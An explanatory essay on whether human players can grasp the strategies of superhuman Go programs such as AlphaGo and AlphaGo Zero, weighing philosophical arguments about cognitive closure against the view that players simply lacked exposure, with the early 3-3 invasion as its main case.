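# Can humans grasp the strategies of superhuman Go programs? AlphaGo and the limits of human concepts

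## The question and what AlphaGo did

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, developed by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. In Seoul in March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, a stone on the right-hand side of the board, became famous. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to an earlier version of the program and then advised its makers, recalled that many players watching thought someone had put the stone down in the wrong place. He wrote "This goes beyond my understanding" as his first note on the move, in a commentary reprinted in *Learning to Play* (2026).

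People may not have played this way before because of a *structural bar*, a limit on what people can grasp that comes from how human minds are made and that more time, teaching or exposure would not remove. The rival view is the *exposure explanation*, that people could have had the idea all along and lacked it only because nobody had shown it to them. Quartz raised both possibilities during the match, writing that human common sense might turn out to be a set of prejudices left by biological and social evolution, or that machines might help people see solutions they had missed. Google wrote after the match that AlphaGo finds solutions that humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider", which leaves the question open. Fan leaned towards exposure. In a statement on Google Arts & Culture, he attributed the program's freedom to its lack of the tradition, theory and teaching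 that shape every human player.

### The game and the move

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a stone or connected group is removed if enemy stones fill every point next to it. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the opponent, and the empty points a player encloses are that player's *territory*. Games usually start in the *corners*, where two edges of the board make territory easier to enclose. Over centuries players worked out *joseki*, standard corner sequences taught as good for both sides. Stones that face the centre enclose little at first but have *influence*, which means they help their owner in later play nearby. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) cites a saying that, counting from the edge, the fourth line brings influence, the third territory, and the second only defeat.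 Black moves first, so White receives points as compensation. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) gives the compensation in the match with Lee as 7.5 points. When players are unequal, the weaker one may take *handicap stones*, which are free moves at the start, and the number needed for an even contest measures the gap in strength.

Move 37 was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press the opponent towards the edge. In an interview in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of AI anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), AlphaGo project lead David Silver explained why the move was shocking. Players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo played one on the fifth. An opponent pressed from the fifth line can extend along the fourth and take a wide strip of territory,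 which players expected to be worth more than the influence gained in the centre.

AlphaGo won the game, but winning does not show that every move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides better evidence for this move. It later ran the game through KataGo, another strong Go program, which would have made one exchange elsewhere first and then played the same move.

According to AlphaGo's data, the chance that a human would play move 37 was 1 in 10,000. This estimate was a prediction based on records of human games, which Quanta Magazine (2017) describes as 100,000 games by top amateurs. It therefore measures players' habits, which both explanations try to account for, and doesn't show how alien the move was, although people often cite it for that purpose. Google also reported a 1 in 10,000 estimate for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played in a game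 he won.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Such brute force fails in Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible board configurations, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. AlphaGo had to examine far fewer positions and judge them better, which it did with a search procedure and two neural networks (layered mathematical functions whose many adjustable weights are set by training).

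The *policy network* proposes moves. To train it, DeepMind took 30 million positions from 160,000 recorded games, paired each with the move the player had chosen, and adjusted the weights of a 13-layer network to make that move more likely (*How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, Scientific American). The trained network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44% (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). Because a network that only imitates people will not get far beyond them, DeepMind then had versions of it play one another and strengthened whatever led to wins, a trial-and-error method called *reinforcement learning*.

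The *value network* estimates the probability of winning from any position. It was trained on another 30 million positions, this time from games the program played against itself. With these estimates, the program doesn't have to play each line out to the end of the game.

During a game, AlphaGo chooses its moves by *tree search*, which simulates many continuations from the current position. The policy network narrows each step to a few plausible moves, and the value network scores the positions they lead to. The program then plays the move that did best across the simulations. With this method, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the other leading Go programs, and it still beat them after giving them four free moves, a large handicap.

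AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and ignores the margin. Scientific American gives the example that it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty. An onlooker who counts territory will take some of its quiet moves for mistakes because AlphaGo has a different aim, not because the onlooker lacks a concept. When Fan went through the data on move 37 at DeepMind after the match, he found that only a few moves earlier the program had predicted a different move. It chose the shoulder hit after White's move 36. That looks more like the result of searching one particular position than of applying a settled principle about fifth-line stones, which is a reason to be careful about crediting a single brilliant move to a concept.

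AlphaGo began by learning from human games, so some of its habits may have been human too. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a DeepMind successor that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It took only the black and white stones as input, used a single network to predict both moves and winners, and judged positions without the fast random playouts that other Go programs used. During training, the network guided a search, the resulting games were used to improve the network's predictions, and the improved network guided a stronger search. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, also without human games.

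AlphaGo Zero is the cleaner case for the question about human concepts, because it did not copy what it shares with human play. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver says that over 40 days of training the program discovered all the joseki that humans play, and later dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which professionals now study. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that the program was slow to master *ladders*, zigzag chases across the board that human beginners learn early. Discover quotes the research team's suggestion that the program "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". The overlap shows that human joseki reflect something in the game itself, not only custom. It is unclear whether humans could not have conceived the new sequences or had just never tried them.

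### Concepts, and what it is to represent one

A *strategic concept* is a reusable way of sorting positions that guides the choice of plan and carries over to positions not seen before. Human Go has many, such as "heavy" and "light" groups of stones and *aji*, the latent possibilities that remain in a position. A heavy group is clumsy to defend and too large to give up, so its owner must look after it and the opponent gains by chasing it. A player who has learned the concept can recognize heavy groups in new positions and plan accordingly. A single move, however good, is not itself a concept. If move 37 expresses one, a player who grasped it would know on which other boards to press a stone from the fifth line.

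A mind or a network *represents* something when it has an inner state that varies with that thing and affects what it does next. It does not need a word for the thing. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, gives an example from handwriting. An image of a letter 32 pixels high and 32 wide is a list of 1,024 numbers. From a hundred images of the letters "i" and "j", a program can derive ten new numbers that capture most of how the images vary, and then use those ten to sort the letters. Each of the ten describes a real feature of the data, but it may not match anything a person would notice. Taylor still thinks it is right to say that software which derives its own features in this way has learned a concept. So when a Go network contains a feature that people have not named, they may or may not be able to learn it.

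Discussions of AlphaGo often treat several abilities as one, though they differ in difficulty. *Representing a position* is the easiest. A Go board has 361 points, each black, white or empty, and any player can take in a position and set it up again from a diagram, so any structural barrier to human understanding would lie elsewhere. *Recognising a good move* means seeing its merit once it is on the board. Fan said he saw the merit of move 37 after about ten seconds, when he noticed how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already in place.

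*Explaining a move* is harder. Fan later wrote that move 37 casts "an invisible net across the board". The image conveys the move's effect but would not help a student find the next such move. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher who watched from London, told Dharna and colleagues that the colleague narrating the game there paused, taken aback, and that people there spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be. *Finding a move unprompted* is harder still. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), chess grandmasters studied positions that researchers had chosen to illustrate AlphaZero's ideas, and a comment on one solution called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Such approval shows only recognition. AlphaGo, by contrast, finds moves but can explain them only with numbers.

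### Three readings of the structural bar

The claim that humans cannot grasp a machine's strategy can mean three things of very different strength.

The strongest is a *bar on grasping*, which means that no human could understand the concept, even with teaching and tools. Philosophers defend a general version of this called *cognitive closure*, the thesis that some truths or concepts are permanently beyond a given kind of mind. There are candidates in Go, but no agreed case. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assured readers that White's move 20 in one of the program's games against itself was not a misprint, and he consulted two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, about other odd choices in the same game. A move like White 20 would qualify if experts, given every available explanation and program, could repeat the machine's evaluation but still not tell which other positions call for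 the same kind of move. Initial astonishment is much weaker evidence, since Fan was astonished by move 37 but came to appreciate it within ten seconds.

A *bar on unaided use* is more modest. People can understand the concept with tools or on paper but cannot apply it in their heads during play. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is an imperfect example, because much of its difficulty lies in the length of the calculation. Jane Street, a trading firm that has published research on computer Go, describes its counterintuitive central formation, its enormous trades, and early choices whose effects appear as much as 100 moves later. A player with a board, a notebook and a strong program can check the variations one at a time, but would find it much harder to keep them all in mind with two hours on the clock. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game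 of Go* (2026) counts finite working memory among the limits on human players. A concept would be out of reach in the same way if recognizing it in a position required weighing more features at once than a player can keep in mind.

On the weakest reading, a *bar on discovery*, humans would not find the concept by themselves but can learn it once shown. The early 3-3 invasion is an example. The 3-3 point lies three lines in from both edges of a corner, and a player who invades there takes the corner territory at once. Teachers considered the move wrong in the opening because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence on the outside. Baker and Fan explain that AlphaGo leaves out the last exchanges of that sequence, so the corner is slightly less secure but the opponent gets only moderate influence. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, said in commentary for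 the American Go Association that the program had shocked professionals by playing the invasion early in just two of a series of 60 games, and then played it about 40 times in 50 games against itself. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried it in an official game. Players can explain why the move works using the existing terms corner, territory and influence.

Evidence for one of these readings need not support another. If people cannot understand an idea even with help, they cannot use it unaided, but they may be able to understand an idea that they cannot use unaided. The centuries in which players did not use the early 3-3 invasion are evidence about whether humans could discover it, not about whether they can understand it. A professional who learns an idea from a program and uses it well shows that humans can grasp that idea, but the program may have others that nobody could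 learn. People might also discover an idea that they cannot use in play, since an analyst could spend months working out on paper something that no one can manage during a game.

The bar on discovery is also hard to tell from the exposure explanation, because on both views people learn the concept once they see it. The views differ over what would have happened without the machine. If the bar is real, teaching people one concept doesn't remove the limit, and the next concept would have to come from a machine too. If players lacked only exposure, they would have found the early 3-3 invasion on their own, given more time or less respect for their teachers.

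## Philosophical arguments from the structure of the mind

Long before AlphaGo, philosophers argued, usually when discussing consciousness or free will, that the structure of the human mind limits what people can think. Go is a good test of their arguments because its rules are exact and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so nobody can blame a failure to understand on a badly posed question.

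### Fodor's case for bounded minds

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, held that human minds are *epistemically bounded*, which means that their organisation rules out certain beliefs, including some true and important ones. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out Fodor's reasoning in four steps:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A mind with a built-in structure can form only some of the possible beliefs about the world.
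3. A mind that can form only some of the possible beliefs must miss some significant truths.
4. Human minds must therefore miss some significant truths.

Fodor remarked that an object with no structure, such as a brick, neither believes nor learns anything. Whatever can learn has some built-in structure for doing so, and he could not see how any such structure would allow every possible belief. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out in *The end of science?* that he meant this to cover all thinking systems, not just evolved brains. That would include a Go network, since its designers fix the arrangement of its layers before training starts. So the argument gives no reason to think that AlphaGo can learn a wider range of things than a human player can, and each could have blind spots that the other lacks.

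It also doesn't show where the blind spots are. The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from the idea that people have an innate faculty for science. He distinguished *problems*, which humans can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot, but he did not think anyone could draw a sharp line between the two. Someone who accepts all of this may still believe that Go contains no mysteries.

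Vlerick accepts that the structure of the human mind limits the beliefs it can form, but denies that humans must therefore miss significant truths. In his view, that inference confuses a representation with the thing it represents. He imagines two creatures that can each pick out a point in space. One uses numerical coordinates. The other divides space into frames, divides the frame that contains the point into smaller frames, and continues until it reaches the point. Perhaps neither can think in the other's way, yet both can find the same point with the same precision. Go players use something like both methods. A game record may give coordinates for the whole board, while players at the table talk about the 3-3 point in a particular corner.

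If Vlerick is right, a person who cannot represent some feature of a Go network might still sort positions in nearly the same way with a different idea. But he shows only that a human equivalent is possible, and he grants that some things may be beyond us. Two representations of the same thing can also differ greatly in usefulness. "XLVII" and "47" name the same number, but only the second is easy to multiply on paper. A human substitute for a machine's concept would have to pick out roughly the same positions and be quick enough to use when choosing a move.

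### McGinn's cognitive closure

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), gave the usual definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. The property need not be strange in itself, and another kind of mind might find it ordinary. McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He admits that the definition shows only that closure is possible, so he needs a separate argument that human minds are closed to this property.

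Bevandić (2017) reconstructs McGinn's argument in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*. People could look for the property that explains how experience depends on the brain through introspection or perception. Introspection acquaints them with their experiences but not with how these depend on the brain. Perception shows them the brain but not the experiences, and theories that explain what people perceive will never need to mention experience. Since neither method can reveal the property, McGinn concludes that humans cannot grasp it at all.

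To make a parallel argument about Go, someone would have to list the ways players form concepts and show that none of them could produce a particular idea. The list would be long, including playing, reading game records, taking lessons, doing mathematics and exploring variations with a program. Being baffled by a move does not show that all of these fail.

McGinn later conjectured that people understand something by breaking it into basic elements and finding the rules by which the elements combine, as in geometry or grammar. He called this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". If he is right, people cannot grasp any parts of the world that don't have this form. Vlerick objects that sciences driven by statistics, such as epidemiology, already fit the pattern badly, and that McGinn cannot know how new tools will affect human reasoning.

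Even if the conjecture is true, it is reassuring about Go. A Go position consists of stones that combine under exact rules. The network that evaluates the position is also combinatorial, since it only multiplies, adds and applies a few other simple operations. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sympathetic to McGinn, suggests that philosophical problems defeat us because they have a holistic character that our combinatorial minds cannot handle. In Go, a stone in one corner may decide a fight in another, which can make a position seem holistic, but it does so through sequences of moves that anyone can play out. People can understand each element and combination, so any difficulty must come from how many there are.

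### Having a theory and grasping it

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn conflates two kinds of understanding. A person has *representational access* to something if they can produce a true theory of it, and *psychological understanding* of a theory if they grasp it intuitively, whether or not the theory is true. McGinn wants to show that humans cannot produce a true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that the subject bewilders us, which concerns only intuitive grasp.

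People can understand a theory that is false, and they can use an accurate theory without understanding it. Astronomers once had a good grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the earth, although the system was false. Physicists today use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, though many of them say that nobody really understands it. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many corners and edges it has, but it's doubtful that any of them can picture it.

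Before 2017, Go teachers understood very well the theory that an early 3-3 invasion gives the opponent too much influence, but the theory was misleading. Today anyone with a strong program has accurate evaluations of positions that they cannot make sense of.

Vlerick and Boudry conclude that a lack of intuitive grasp does not matter much for science, because a theory can be true and useful without it. That conclusion does not carry over well to Go. An engineer can build a device that relies on quantum mechanics without having a feel for superposition, but a Go player has to choose moves at the board and has little besides intuition to choose them by. Representational access to good Go is now easy to get, but players want the psychological understanding that Vlerick and Boudry set aside.

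### Minds with and without tools

Vlerick also objects that arguments for closure are based on what the unassisted mind can do, although human knowledge depends on assistance. McGinn compared our weakness at some problems with our inability to fly, and Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Writing and mathematics similarly extend what we can think, and so do other people, since no scientist works out a theory from nothing.

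Vlerick thinks such aids change how people reason as well as how much they can process. Kant argued that humans can only conceive of space and time as absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them otherwise. Boudry and colleagues infer that anyone who declares something a mystery must show that no possible combination of aids, including aids nobody has invented yet, would bring people closer to solving it.

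That heavy burden counts strongly against the claim that humans cannot grasp the programs' strategies, but not against the claim that they cannot use them unaided. Tournament players have a clock and no computer, and they may not move the stones around to try out variations. Their situation fits a description in *On Fodor's Problem*, where the philosopher Peter Carruthers observes that individual thought often runs without external support and takes seconds or minutes. He sees no reason to expect such thought to match what science can do.

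But some tools have a lasting effect on the people who use them. Students of quantum mechanics begin by calculating even trivial results and trusting the mathematics. After years of practice, according to Boudry and colleagues, experts can often feel that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why, and can guess what sort of answer a calculation will give. Students also learn to picture the atom as a tiny solar system, then drop that picture once it has helped them towards a better one. A Go player might similarly check hundreds of judgements against a program until they can make some of them without it.

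Boudry and colleagues expect any limit on human understanding to feel gradual, so that each step takes more effort than the last but progress never stops at a definite point. In Go, players would learn to use a machine's idea in simple positions but apply it less reliably as positions became more complicated. This decline could still come from the structure of the mind if no amount of practice reduced it much.

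### The comparison with other animals

A simpler argument for limits starts from other species. McGinn observes that a monkey may grasp things a rat cannot, and that people grasp things a monkey cannot, such as the property of being an electron. Writers who share his view often add that no dog will ever learn the rules of chess. Human brains come from the same evolutionary process as those of dogs and monkeys, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that process had removed every limit in humans alone. Our ancestors did not need to evaluate Go positions, and Pinker argues that natural selection is economical and would not have favored brainpower they did not need.

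This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion is at best probable, and it depends on humans resembling other animals in the relevant way. Boudry and colleagues doubt that they do. They compare animal minds to adding machines, which can do only a fixed set of tasks, and human minds to general-purpose computers, which can run indefinitely many programs. They think human minds differ because people pool what they know and keep adding to their tools.

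They also imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time, because humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. The story shows that what a species evolved to do is a poor guide to what it can learn. It does not show that humans can learn everything, because the aliens might have been right about some other topic nobody has thought of.

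Bevandić recounts a different disanalogy, from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. Rats do not understand trigonometry, but they are not puzzled by it either. Kriegel argues that being puzzled by a problem requires understanding it, which means knowing what would count as a solution. Go players are in a better position than rats because they know exactly what they are asking when they wonder why the program played a certain move.

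A possible reply comes from McGinn, who describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind might notice that some events need explaining, yet never form the idea of an atom. In Go, Kriegel's condition is also too easy to meet. The possible answers to "Where should Black play?" are the empty points on the board and a pass, and a beginner understands all of them. If the question is why a move is good, a player can know that the answer would be some feature shared by positions where such moves are good, and still be unable to say what it is. Human players are clearly not like rats faced with trigonometry, but this rules out only the most extreme kind of incomprehension.

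### Can learning add new concepts?

Fodor had a more radical reason for thinking that minds have fixed limits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he argued that all lexical concepts, roughly those that a single word expresses, are innate. On his account, people learn a concept by guessing what it applies to and testing the guess on examples. But to make the guess, they must already be able to express the condition that the examples satisfy. A Go student who works out what makes a group "heavy" must already have the ideas of defending, size and giving up. Learning can therefore combine existing concepts and show which combinations are useful, but it cannot add *expressive power*, the range of conditions that a mind can formulate. If this is right, humans can never think a truth that no combination of their innate basic concepts can express.

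Vlerick finds it implausible that Aristotle was born with the materials for the concept of a proton. For Go it doesn't matter much who is right, because the game needs so few basic concepts. With the words "black", "white", "empty", "and", "or" and "not", plus names for the points, a person can define any class of positions, if necessary by listing its members. The rules are just as easy to express, including those that refer to earlier positions. Humans can therefore express every strategic concept in Go.

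Almost every way of sorting Go positions into two classes, however, is too complicated to describe in a book of a million characters. Go has roughly 10<sup>170</sup> positions, so there are about 2 to the power of 10<sup>170</sup> ways to sort them. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or 10<sup>2,000,000</sup>, possible books of that length, which is far fewer.

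Any concept that a network uses can be described, since its weights, together with the instructions for using them, describe everything it does. For a network like AlphaGo Zero's, this description is a list of some tens of millions of numbers. People can use a Go concept like "heavy" because it can be taught with a sentence and a few dozen examples. If some Go concepts are beyond human understanding, they would have to be ones that fit into the network but have no version short enough for a person to remember and use.

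The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's picture of learning. Her main example is how children learn to count. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four, five" as a meaningless rhyme. Over many months the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At some point the child notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object, and from then on every number word has a meaning, including those for quantities the child could not previously represent exactly. Carey calls this *bootstrapping*. The learner first picks up a set of symbols, knowing how they relate to one another but not what they mean, and then uses them to build a concept that was not available before. A defender of Fodor can answer that the child could not have noticed the pattern without already having some idea of "one more".

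Bootstrapping describes something that Go students do, whichever side of that dispute is right. They hear a teacher call groups "heavy" long before they can pick one out themselves, and the word gives them something to attach later examples to. A teacher could introduce a machine's concept in the same way, by naming a set of positions that the program treats alike and letting students work out what the positions have in common. Boudry and colleagues cite related work by Carey and Elizabeth Spelke on *mapping across domains*, in which people apply the principles of one subject to another. They note that such mappings can build on each other, as when Newton explained the orbits of planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Rutherford later used the planets to explain the atom. Much of the language of Go comes from this kind of mapping. Players find "heavy" and "light" useful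 even though the physical weight of the stones doesn't matter to the game.

A person can also rely on someone or something else to apply a concept. Vlerick takes several cases from the philosopher Rellihan, including a colour-blind man who sorts red objects by asking his wife and a layman who identifies acids with litmus paper. Rellihan says that these people have acquired new concepts, while Vlerick says only that they have gained access to the things in question. A player who asks a program whether a position belongs to some class is like the layman with the litmus paper, and will sort positions correctly as long as the program is available.

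### Are machine abstractions incommensurable with ours?

The arguments so far concern human minds in general, but Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, argues from the nature of deep neural networks, with AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as the opening examples. These networks find their own ways of abstracting from data, without a programmer choosing the features. Fazi holds that one party can communicate an abstraction to another only if they have some common experience to refer to, and that humans and computing machines have none. Fazi concludes that their abstractions are *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. AlphaGo Zero is an especially clear case for Fazi because neither its training games nor its internal representations came from human play. On this view, researchers who try to explain such systems may find nothing to translate, because no human representation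 of the machine's abstractions was ever possible.

Fazi illustrates the point with a network that recognises a handwritten zero. A person might see an upright oval, whereas the network detects patterns of lighter and darker pixels in a grid of numbers. Fazi adds that a person "would have not (and could have not)" formed these representations. It is easy to believe that people would not have found the network's features, and both the exposure explanation and a bar on discovery predict this. But the structural claim is that people could not have found them, and describing how the network differs from us does not establish that.

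Common ground is also easier to find in Go than in handwriting. A person reading a handwritten zero has a lifetime of drawing and seeing shapes, while the network has only pixels. In Go, the player and the program have the same stones, the same rules and the same goal of winning. The program's rediscovery of human joseki would be surprising if people and networks needed a shared way of life before one could learn from the other. Studies of what game-playing networks encode address the empirical question of how far this overlap extends inside the networks.

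Fazi's own discussion of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn weakens the conclusion further. Kuhn argued that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, but he denied that this makes them impossible to compare. He also distinguished translation from interpretation, since people can learn a term that has no equivalent in their own language. English-speaking Go players, for example, learned the term *aji*, which has no exact English equivalent. If a network's concepts cannot be translated into existing Go vocabulary, extending the vocabulary may solve the problem.

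Fazi cites the information scholar Jenna Burrell, who attributes some of the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between calculations over very many variables and human-scale reasoning. This part of the case is about size, so it applies to Go however much experience the player and the program share.

### Universal explainers and finite memory

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks no concept is inherently closed to humans. He calls us *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that any other being can. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, so it could run any program given enough time and memory. By his reasoning, minds differ physically only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with the same technology that gives any other being its advantage.

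Deutsch was answering the suggestion, which he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, that some beings might have special hardware for concepts that we lack, just as we seem to have hardware for quantum mechanics that apes lack. He replies that special hardware can only be another computer, and that an artificial device sending the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job. He argues that people who fail to understand something usually lack the software. For example, nothing in the brain of one of his acquaintances prevents them from learning Mandarin, but they will never do the work, even though they would like to speak it. Applied to Go, this is a very strong form of the exposure explanation.

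Patel disputes that people can expand the speed and memory of a brain so easily. The objection is theoretical as well as practical, because a universal computer, in the mathematical sense, has unlimited memory and no brain does. With a fixed memory, a player may be unable to use a concept only because it has too many cases. Suppose that a good plan depends on five yes-or-no features of the position, in a way that follows no simpler pattern. A player can learn the right plan for all 32 combinations. If the plan depends on twenty features, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and no player will learn them all. The chess endgame databases provide real cases of this kind.

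Deutsch would say that the player should get more memory. If a notebook counts as extra memory, this overcomes the limit on what the player can grasp, but it does not help someone who must play unaided. The kind of addition needed also matters. Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could in principle give it a fully human intellect. Even if he is right, no amount of teaching would do this, so an ape with an unchanged brain still faces a structural limit. People who needed an implant to understand a Go concept would face the same kind of limit.

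Fodor raised another difficulty in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He accepts that one can build a computation of any complexity from a small set of basic operations, but denies that this tells us what a creature can learn. An engineer could assemble a language-processing system from simple parts, but it doesn't follow that experience could assemble the same system in a child. Likewise, the fact that some arrangement of a human brain would evaluate Go positions like AlphaGo Zero does not mean that any course of study would produce that arrangement.

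### Running the network by hand

People can run AlphaGo Zero's program in the sense that they can do its arithmetic. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced two sizes of its network in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and the smaller had 20 blocks. The main layers are called *convolutional*. The first block has one and each of the other 19 has two, so 38 follow the first.

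Inside the network, 256 grids of 19 by 19 numbers stand for the position. To work out a single number in the next layer, a person would look at the same 3-by-3 window in all 256 grids, multiply each of the 2,304 numbers there by its own weight, and add up the results. At one multiplication a second, this takes 38 minutes. Each layer has 256 new grids with 361 points each, so the total for the 38 layers is

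38 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 361 = 8,091,205,632 multiplications.

That comes to about 256 years without sleep. The first layer and the final output steps would add less than six months. The person would then have a probability for each possible move in one position and an estimate of who is winning. AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates many positions before each move, and evaluating a thousand positions by hand would take about a quarter of a million years.

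A person who lived long enough to finish one pass of the network's calculation would have represented everything the network represented, in the same form and order, but would not have the network's concepts. Shown a new position that differed by a few stones, they would have to start again to say whether the same plan still worked. Fazi remarks that even if a human mind could perform the network's calculation, this would hardly count as a meaningful form of understanding. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding them.

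One common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Someone who takes Vlerick's crane seriously might similarly credit the concept to the person together with the paper. That system does sort new positions correctly, though extremely slowly. But the tools Vlerick praises usually do more for their users. When Einstein finished a calculation, he could think further with the result and see what it implied elsewhere. The person working through the weights on paper gets only a verdict on one position. If that counted as grasping a concept, nothing in Go would be beyond human grasp, because any literate person with the weights and enough time could do it.

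The calculation also produces 3.5 million intermediate numbers, which might be more useful than its final result. Suppose the person looks through the sheets for a middle layer and notices that one grid has high values around groups with little room to live. After checking this on other positions, they could recognise such groups at a glance and skip most of the arithmetic that led to the grid. They would then have a concept in the full sense, even if it matched the network's only approximately. Another grid might depend on so many details of the whole board that no summary came close, and the person could find its values only by redoing the sums. A general theory of the mind cannot show which kind of grid is more common or contributes more to winning, because that depends on how much of what a trained network computes has a short description.

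## How inherited practice can hide good strategies

According to the exposure explanation, Go players could have understood AlphaGo's ideas long before 2016, so its supporters have to say why so many capable people overlooked them. They point out that players learn mostly from one another. A student learns joseki and proverbs from a teacher, copies the openings of players who win, and gives up moves that lose. These habits save players from working out the game alone, but they can also lead a whole community to agree on a good way of playing and stop looking for a better one.

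### One exchange too many

The early 3-3 invasion shows how inherited practice can hide a good strategy. It targets a stone on the 4-4 point, which leaves room for the invader to live in the corner behind it. AlphaGo left out the exchanges that come after the invader has taken the corner and the opponent has built a wall outside. In these exchanges, the invader reaches round the end of the wall along the second line, the opponent blocks, the invader connects, and the opponent covers the last weak point in the wall.

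These moves look harmless because the opponent has to answer them, so the invader doesn't lose a turn. But they also repair a weak point in the opponent's wall. Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion* (2021) explains that the invader can safely play elsewhere instead, because the corner stones can still live if the opponent attacks them first. The weak point then remains, and the opponent has no good way to use an extra move there. Lin (2017), in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, calls this a blind spot in Go theory, since everyone who had learned the joseki played the exchanges automatically. Players had judged the invasion by the position at the end of the textbook sequence, so they thought the invasion itself was a mistake when the problem was the last few moves.

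Many teachers then forbade the move, and Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'* recalls that the program's invasions embarrassed them. A writer for the American Go Association thought that any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who invaded so early, and that a teacher would have screamed. Lin credits AlphaGo with being the first, apart from beginners, to play the invasion against a lone 4-4 stone. So people did think of the move, but their teachers corrected it before anyone had worked out the better continuation.

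Professionals soon took the idea further. At first they used the invasion to trade the outside for the corner, then used their next turn to limit the wall. Li Zhe, a Chinese professional, argued that the invasion's real purpose was to take away the 4-4 stone's base, which could turn the wall into a target. In April 2017 he invaded on the seventh move of a game and then played as if to attack the wall. Lin describes Li's contribution as a human development of AlphaGo's idea. Ke Jie, whom many considered the best player in the world, began invading in almost every official game. According to the forum thread *O Meien on AlphaGo*, Japanese professionals could also explain the invasion with the old concept of *overconcentration*, or having too many stones doing the same work in one area.

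Such explanations may be too easy to accept. In another thread, *On AI vs human thinking*, the player Bill Spight asks of a sequence that replaces the old exchange, "Why didn't I think of that?" A second player warns that people who already know the program's answer will accept reasons they would otherwise reject. Li's games are better evidence of understanding because he found a use for the invasion that went beyond copying the moves.

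### How many games it takes

Players might have found the better sequence by comparing results, but small advantages are very hard to see in wins and losses. Suppose that one move wins 50% of games and another wins 52%. A player tries each move in *n* games and accepts a difference as real only if luck would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the better move (a *power* of 80%), the player needs

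*n* = 2.8² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800 games with each move.

The terms in brackets measure how much individual results vary, and 0.02 is the difference to detect. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because the difference is squared, detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many games.

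The full comparison between the two moves needs 19,600 games, more than any professional plays. In *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014) used a database that ran to 2009 and found 520 games that Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese professional whose career began in the 1960s, played as Black. If he had divided those games equally between the two moves, the better move would have had the worse record about one time in three.

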